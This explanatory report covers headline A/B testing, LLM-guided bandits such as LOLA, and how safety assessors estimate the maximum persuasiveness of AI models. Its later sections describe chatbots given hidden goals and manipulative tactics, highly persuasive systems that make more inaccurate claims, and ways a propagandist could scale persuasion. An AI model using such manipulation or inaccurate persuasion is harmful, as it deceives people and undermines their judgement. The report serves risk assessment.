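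Each time a visitor loaded a page, the site's software showed one of the packages at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. In one test, a plain headline about New York's water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, while one about Yoko Ono's fight against fracking drew 34 from 2,734. The second headline's click rate was about twice as high, but nobody measured whether the people who clicked then changed their minds about fracking.

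Headline tests measure clicks rather than changes of mind, and Swayable found no correlation between the two for videos. Choosing headlines by clicks also favors qualities that a campaign may not want. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues found across 22,743 of Upworthy's tests that negative language attracted readers.

The archive has two other weaknesses. Between June 2013 and January 2014, the site probably showed the same package to many visitors in a row instead of randomising. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, this affected 22% of the tests but did not materially change the findings of six earlier studies. Editors also decided when to stop each test while watching its results, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

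### How often models pick the winning headline

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used the 17,681 tests that compared headlines, with an average of 4.4 headlines each, to try three ways of predicting the winner. The simplest was to ask a language model which headline was catchiest, with or without a few examples. The second was to convert each headline into an embedding and fit a regression that predicts its click rate. The third was to fine-tune a language model on the results of past tests. The paper checked all three on tests not used for fitting.

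In a July 2024 draft, Ye and colleagues had set the easier task of picking the better of two headlines whose click rates differed significantly.

| Method | Better of two clearly different headlines | Best of all headlines in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 49–54% | 30–34% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 57–64% | 38–40% |
| Best embedding model | 82.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 83.4% | 46.9% |
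| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | not tested | 48.8% |

Fitting a model to past clicks improved predictions far more than prompting a larger model did. People predicted no better than chance, even for pairs of headlines that clearly differed.

The 83% is high partly because the draft counted only the headline pairs that differed significantly, which were 28% of the total, and left out the harder ones. If a model got 83% of those pairs and 55% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be about 63%. The 33% for random guessing is puzzling, because the published numbers of headlines per test imply about 25%. If 25% is the right benchmark, the models beat random guessing by more than the 33% figure suggests.

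As in the forecasting studies, noise prevents even a perfect model from picking the recorded winner every time. Each headline had about 3,600 showings, and the average click rate was 1.35%, so a measured rate has a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points. If true rates within a test are normally distributed, the 28% figure implies that their standard deviation is about 0.29 points. A model that predicted every true rate exactly would then pick the recorded winner in about 81% of all pairs.

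Newer prompted models seem to do better. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, gave two models 188 Upworthy tests with clear winners. Each model estimated 30 times how likely a generic reader was to click on each headline. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 62% of tests and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 55%. Tests in the wider sample had about four headlines each, so chance would be roughly 25%. But clear winners are easier to spot, and both models are newer than the public archive, so their training data may have included some of the results.

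Asking the same models to imagine ten readers with different demographic characteristics reduced their accuracy to 42% and 39%. Simulating an audience in more detail can therefore give less accurate predictions about real readers than asking a simple question.

Evidence from web pages is less encouraging. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a study by Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. The study used Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winners of 330 real tests from screenshots. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.14, and a more expensive model did no better. On the tests with statistically significant results, it scored 0.11, which could be due to chance.

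The judge voted many times on each test, and its score rose to 0.31 on the significant tests where its votes mostly agreed. In a follow-up with new tests, the judge voted unanimously on 33 and was right on 76% of them. But always picking the new version of the page would have been right on 94% of those 33 tests. Thirty-three tests are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a model's consistent votes are not evidence that those votes are right.

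### How a bandit learns while it chooses

A standard two-headline test loses clicks because half the visitors in it see the worse headline. Suppose headline A has a true click rate of 2%, headline B has 1%, and 10,000 people will visit. A publisher who shows each headline to 2,500 people and then shows A to the remaining 5,000 gets 50 + 25 + 100 = 175 clicks. Showing A to everyone would have produced 200.

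A multi-armed bandit algorithm is designed to lose fewer clicks by showing the better headline to more visitors as results arrive. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. On each pull, the gambler can choose the machine that has paid best so far or one they know less about. If the algorithm showed B only 1,000 times in the example, the publisher would get 190 clicks.

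Ye and colleagues used a common rule called the upper confidence bound. It gives each headline an optimistic estimate and shows the one with the highest:

bound = c/n + α√(log t / n)

c is the number of clicks on the headline, n is the number of times it has been shown, t is the total number of showings for all the headlines, and α, set to 0.08, controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term is large for a headline with few showings, so the algorithm keeps trying headlines that could still prove good.

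This method's weakness is that it starts with no information. A news story may be stale within a day or two, and the algorithm can waste much of that time on poor headlines.

### How LOLA combines predictions with clicks

LOLA starts the bandit with a model's predictions. First, the fine-tuned Llama model predicts each headline's click rate, p. The algorithm then treats that prediction as if it came from m earlier showings. Trying several values on separate data led the researchers to m = 1,000, so a predicted rate of 1.8% counts as 18 clicks from 1,000 showings. Adding these imaginary results to the real ones gives a second bound:

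second bound = (c + mp)/(n + m) + α√(log t / (n + m))

For each headline, LOLA takes the smaller of the two bounds. It then shows the headline for which that number is highest, records whether the visitor clicks, and repeats the calculation for the next visitor. An invented example with two headlines shows the difference from an ordinary bandit:

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks so far | 6 from 400 showings | 1 from 100 showings |
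| First bound (clicks only) | 2.50% | 2.99% |
| Model's prediction | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Second bound (clicks and prediction) | 2.25% | 1.60% |
| Smaller of the two | 2.25% | 1.60% |

An ordinary bandit would show B next, because B has been shown so few times that it could still be the better headline. LOLA shows A instead, because the prediction and the early clicks both suggest that B is worse.

Taking the smaller bound protects against predictions that are too high. Suppose the model had predicted 3% for B, whose true rate is 1%. LOLA would show B next, but if clicks arrived at the true rate, it would return to A after about 170 more showings of B. With the second bound alone, it would return to A only after nearly 1,300 more showings.

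Predictions that are too low are harder to correct. If B's true rate were 2.5% but the model had predicted 1%, LOLA would not show B again until A had received about 10,000 more showings. Ye and colleagues consider this the smaller risk, since each test has several poor headlines and only one best headline. But it is the more serious error for anyone looking for an exceptional message, because a text that works for reasons absent from the model's training data would get a low score and then very few showings to correct it.

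### What LOLA gained

Ye and colleagues compared the methods in simulations, using each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. The standard test in these simulations spent the first 20% of showings equally on all the headlines and the rest on the leader. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA received than each alternative:

| Showings available per headline | Than a standard test | Than a bandit alone | Than the model alone |
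|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With 50 showings per headline, clicks provide almost no information, so LOLA does about as well as the model alone. With more showings, the bandit catches up and the model alone falls behind.

The standard test was a weak baseline. Even in the bottom row, it showed each headline only 200 times before choosing, which would produce about three clicks per headline, while Upworthy's real tests showed each one about 3,600 times. The simulation also favours live learning over the model, because it treats noise in the recorded click rates as real differences. A bandit can learn those differences from simulated clicks, but no model could predict them from the text.

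The simulation also gave each headline a constant click rate, but Upworthy's staff believed the audience could vary from day to day, for example when a story about a celebrity brought in that celebrity's fans.

Lee (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, supports the basic idea with a live experiment on an online comics platform, where a similar method chose which readers' comments to display. Starting from a language model's estimates helped most after only a small amount of feedback had arrived. But *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that such estimates may not carry over from one subject to another. A model fitted to Upworthy's readers in 2013 could give a political campaign poor starting estimates.

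### Many small tests or a few large ones

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) showed that the best number of messages to test on a limited number of readers depends on how common extreme successes are. Their paper, *A/B Testing*, is an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*.

If new ideas differ little in their effects, a small test is almost useless. Suppose nearly all new ideas change clicks by less than 1%, and a small test has a margin of error of 10%. Even an excellent result would then be mostly luck, and the firm should ignore it. A larger test can change the decision, so a few large tests are better than many small ones.

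The advice reverses if the distribution of effects is fat-tailed, meaning that a few ideas are far better than the rest. An idea that doubles clicks will stand out even in a small test. A larger test helps detect small improvements, but these add little to the total gain, so the firm should use its visitors to try more ideas. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, small tests are better when the average of the effects' cubed sizes (the third moment) is infinite. For the family of distributions they fitted, this happens when a shape parameter called the degrees of freedom is below 3. In 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, they estimated this parameter at between 1 and 2, which indicates a very fat tail.

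Headline effects look much less extreme than those of search engine changes. If true click rates were normally distributed and 28% of pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, about 15% should differ at the 1% level. The actual figure is 17%, which could reflect a slightly fatter tail than normal or differences between tests in audience and sample size. These totals don't rule out a few extraordinary headlines, but most of the variation is ordinary. This is plausible because headlines for one article all advertise the same story, while search engine changes can be of very different kinds.

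The shape of the distribution of persuasive effects is unknown. The spread measured in tests of campaign advertisements isn't enough to tell whether a few were far better than the rest, and the noise in each estimate would make such outliers hard to detect.

Even when effects are bunched, a publisher may do better to test more than a few headlines. Azevedo and colleagues assume that a firm can adopt every idea that works, but a publisher needs only one headline per article. With 16,000 showings, about what Upworthy used per test, and the normal distribution estimated above, picking the leader of four headlines gives an expected click rate of 1.60%. Spreading the same showings over 14 headlines raises it to 1.67%, because having more headlines to choose from outweighs the noisier results. With 40 headlines, it falls to 1.63%.

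This assumes that the extra headlines are as good on average as the first four, which is more plausible now that a language model can draft them. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments at Netflix. They found that a large firm should run many more and smaller tests if testing costs nothing, even when effects are normally distributed. When effects are bunched, each test has a minimum useful size, but Netflix has enough users to run many tests of that size.

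### What live results can and cannot correct

Live results reduce noise because each showing adds information about the actual message. They also correct a model's mistakes, quickly for messages it overrates and slowly for those it underrates. Past experiments can correct some errors too. In simulations for *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a language model's answers implied an effect of 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, and calibrating them against human data brought the estimate almost exactly to the true figure. Calibration worked because the simulated messages affected people only in ways that the model's answers reflected. Without this assumption, the calibrated estimates were also wrong.

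A bandit can only find the best message on its list, which may be worse than one the campaign already has. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), a language model writes a varied set of headlines for a bandit to test, which makes a good candidate more likely but doesn't guarantee one. A campaign can protect itself by including its best existing message in the test, so that the algorithm will keep showing it if no new text beats it.

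Live testing also can't correct for measuring the wrong outcome. If clicks are unrelated to persuasion, finding the most clickable headline faster doesn't help a campaign change minds. Ye and colleagues note that LOLA could maximise time spent on the site instead, but that measure did no better than clicks in Swayable's comparison.

Using attitudes as the outcome is possible but expensive, because survey participants must be paid. Recruiting 16,000 of them at $2.50 each would cost $40,000, while Upworthy's visitors came for free. The expense is not due to headlines differing more than persuasive messages do. A headline needs about 1,600 showings before the noise in its measured click rate is as small as the typical difference between headlines. By the same standard, an advertisement from the 2018 American elections would need about 310 survey participants, and one from the 2020 presidential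 race about 5,400.

Lasting changes in attitude also take time to measure. A bandit can use a survey answer given straight after reading, but if the campaign cares about opinions a month later, the results will arrive too late to guide most of the bandit's choices. A campaign that wants signatures on an online petition has neither problem, because it can count them as they arrive and have the bandit maximise them directly.

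## Estimating the most persuasive AI system for risk assessment

Safety assessors want to know how persuasive an AI model could be if someone tried hard to misuse it. Most experiments instead report a model's average effect under whatever instructions the researchers chose.

The upper end of AI persuasion could mean the best-designed system or the most persuadable people. Researchers can't measure how far a conversation moved the most persuadable people, because they don't know how each person would have answered without it. In the Levers study, final answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for initial answers. Even if every conversation had the same effect, about one person in 20 would appear to have moved at least 25 points more than average.

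### The maximal-persuasion estimate

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect of the most persuasive systems they had tested, taking into account the model, its instructions, its training and its use of personal information.

| | Average system | Most persuasive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
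| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The last two rows imply between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average system. The 26.5 points are partly due to the audience, because people who already agree can't move as far. In both groups, the most persuasive systems were about 70% more effective than average.

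Simply picking the combination with the best results would have exaggerated its effect because of the winner's curse. With a standard deviation of 15 points and 200 people talking to each system, the best of 100 equally persuasive systems would appear about 2.7 points better than it is. The researchers avoided this with cross-fitting, which works as follows when a fitted model makes the choice:

1. Divide the conversations into several parts, for example five.
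2. Fit a model to four of the parts. Hackenburg and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted attitude change from the features of the system, such as which language model and persuasion strategy it used.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the results in the fifth part.
4. Repeat this until every part has had its turn, so that each conversation has a prediction from a model fitted without it.
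5. Select the conversations with the highest predictions, and compare those participants' actual attitudes with the control group's.

The researchers selected 500 conversations, fewer than 1% of the total. The prediction for each conversation didn't use the participant's own reaction, so a conversation couldn't be selected because of a lucky reaction.

The estimate of 15.9 points, based on 500 conversations, has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points. It probably understates the effect of the most persuasive system. The 500 conversations may have come from several systems, and an average over several systems can't be higher than the true effect of the best one. The random forest may also have failed to identify the best combination, and the experiment left many combinations untested.

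One model and one prompt can explain most of the estimate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an average effect of 11.8 points. Choosing its replies with the reward model added about 1 point, and in that experiment the instruction to use facts and evidence was about 3 points better than the average strategy. Together these come to nearly 16 points. Many of the selected conversations probably used this instruction, because they averaged 22 claims, and that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims with it and fewer than ten with other instructions.

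### The best prompt did not stay the best

Cross-fitting shows how well a choice works for new people in the same experiment, but not whether it will work with other models, issues or audiences, because the held-out data come from that experiment.

In the Levers study, the information prompt, which is an instruction to use facts, beat a basic instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points (interval 1.84 to 2.75). Luck in choosing the best of eight prompts would account for only a few tenths of a point of that lead, so the winner's curse was not a serious problem here.

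Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots discussed either raising the US federal minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The researchers measured how much each chatbot increased the share of people who took its side, compared with a placebo group. These are the results in percentage points:

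| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Across all the models, the information prompt had no overall advantage in either experiment. In August, for example, it produced an effect of 19.6 points on immigration, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt, and 13.9 points on the minimum wage, compared with 13.3 for the plain prompt.

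Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The evidence for the harm is stronger. GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 points is more than two and a half times its standard error, and a newer GPT model showed an even larger drop with new participants. The August gains for Claude and Grok were less than one point, small enough to be due to chance, and the November gains are also uncertain.

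The Levers study covered hundreds of British issues and measured agreement from 0 to 100, while the American experiments covered two issues and counted how many people changed sides. These and other differences could explain why the average gain disappeared, but not why GPT did worse with the information prompt while Claude did not, because both models were tested on the same issues, with the same question and pool of participants. OpenAI's earlier models had not shown this weakness in the Levers study, where GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained more from the prompt than the older GPT-4o did.

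One possible explanation is that newer models already use enough facts when simply asked to be persuasive, so demanding more facts crowds out other approaches. Chen and colleagues had language models identify ten strategies in the conversations and rate how much each one appeared. With the plain prompt, chatbots appealed more to moral values, and GPT-5 also urged people to act much more often, for example by calling their representative. Attitudes changed more in conversations with more calls to action, while the use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to attitude change. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already agrees, so the calls to action may be a result of persuasion. The Levers study provides better evidence on facts because it assigned prompts at random and found that those producing more claims were also more persuasive.

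Choosing the wrong prompt could lead an assessor to seriously underestimate how persuasive a model is. Someone who tested the November models with only the "best" prompt from the Levers study would have estimated GPT-5's effect at 11.0 points and ranked it last of the four. With the plain prompt, its effect was 20.4 points and it ranked first.

### What developers and public institutes measure

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a persuasive effect, in points, above which a model would count as too dangerous.

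In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its main process for preparing for severe risks. The framework tracks risks that meet five criteria, including being measurable and being either instantaneous or irremediable. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

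OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, its post *Path to Astra*, about a model that had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out detailed capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better response to this risk than testing it beforehand.

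There is a good case for monitoring because it can reveal how people actually use a model and how many accounts are involved, which no survey experiment can. But it can't easily show whether anyone changed their mind, it doesn't cover people who run an open model on their own computers, and it starts only after the model is available.

Google tests for manipulation before release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory capability level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen through interactions with the model and be reasonably likely to cause severe additional harm. This wording fits a manipulative chatbot better than a propagandist who uses a model to write thousands of posts.

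*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with a model that had a hidden goal of favouring one side, or read cards that also favoured one side. Some versions of the model were instructed to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt, while others were given only the goal.

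The researchers recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their opinions, and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They reported the results as odds ratios. If 20% of card readers and 30% of chatbot users reversed their opinions, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, giving an odds ratio of 1.7. The odds ratio is still a comparison of averages, and it measures the model's advantage over one-sided text. It therefore can't be compared directly with the Levers estimates, which used a control group that received no persuasion on the issue.

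On public policy, the model changed opinions more than the cards did, both with and without manipulative instructions. The instructions raised the share of replies containing manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make the model detectably more persuasive. An assessor therefore can't estimate how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative tactics.

The results also varied by subject and country. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results from India differed from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google uses these methods to test its models, but warns that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

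By 2024, Anthropic and Meta had also begun to mention manipulation or related risks in public documents, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Of the human experiments described here, only the Levers study, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to run, includes an estimate designed to approach a best case. The institute recommends monitoring persuasion in future models, although it says there is currently little evidence of people using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale.

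### Persuasion at scale without an exceptional message

A propagandist can gain only a limited amount from scoring drafts offline because the best message is hard to find. Even the Levers reward model made developers' models only about 6% more persuasive. In the same study, personal information about the audience also helped little, adding an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64).

But a propagandist can gain more without searching for an exceptional message, by using conversations instead of single messages or by switching to a newer model. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, probably because OpenAI had trained it differently. Hackenburg and colleagues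 also estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.59 points more persuasive, although the pattern was unclear among developers' own models.

Chatbots can already be more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots increased support on the immigration issue by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the 5.9 came from an earlier experiment and was adjusted for differences between the participants. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections, so the format probably accounts for some of the advantage. The chatbots argued for the assigned side in every conversation in the first experiment, and only one refused in the second.

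Volume also matters, because doubling the audience for an average message does as much as finding a message twice as persuasive. If messages vary as much as American campaign advertisements did, only about 2% are twice as persuasive as average. A propagandist can then use live tests to show the best-performing messages to more people, provided the tests measure something related to persuasion.

People's attention limits how much an AI system can persuade them. Participants in the Levers study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they talked for nine minutes on average. People outside a paid study may be less patient. A propagandist can spread posts more easily than conversations, but single messages persuade less and have to compete with everything else in a person's feed. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media could have similar effects on a much larger scale,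 but they did not test this.

### How far should an assessor search?

An assessor who tries only a few prompts may miss much of what a determined user could find. OpenAI treats the abilities drawn out of a model in a single attempt as a lower bound. Google notes that others may put much more effort into eliciting them than its own assessors do.

How much the assessor misses depends on how widely prompts differ in their effects. Suppose the prompts' true effects on one model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. An assessor who measures eight prompts very precisely can expect the best to be 1.4 points above average. A propagandist who tests 100 prompts on 225 people each would choose one about 1.8 points above average. Gaining the extra 0.4 points would take 22,500 participants, or about $56,000 at $2.50 each.

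If a few prompts are far better than the rest, a wider search could find a much more persuasive one. The two GPT-5 prompts differed by more than 9 points, which suggests that the range can be large for some models. Assessors should therefore repeat the search for each new model, including both plain instructions and the prompts that did best in earlier searches, and measure the best prompt's effect on people whose responses weren't used to choose it. Publishing the number of prompts they tried would help others judge how much a wider search might add.
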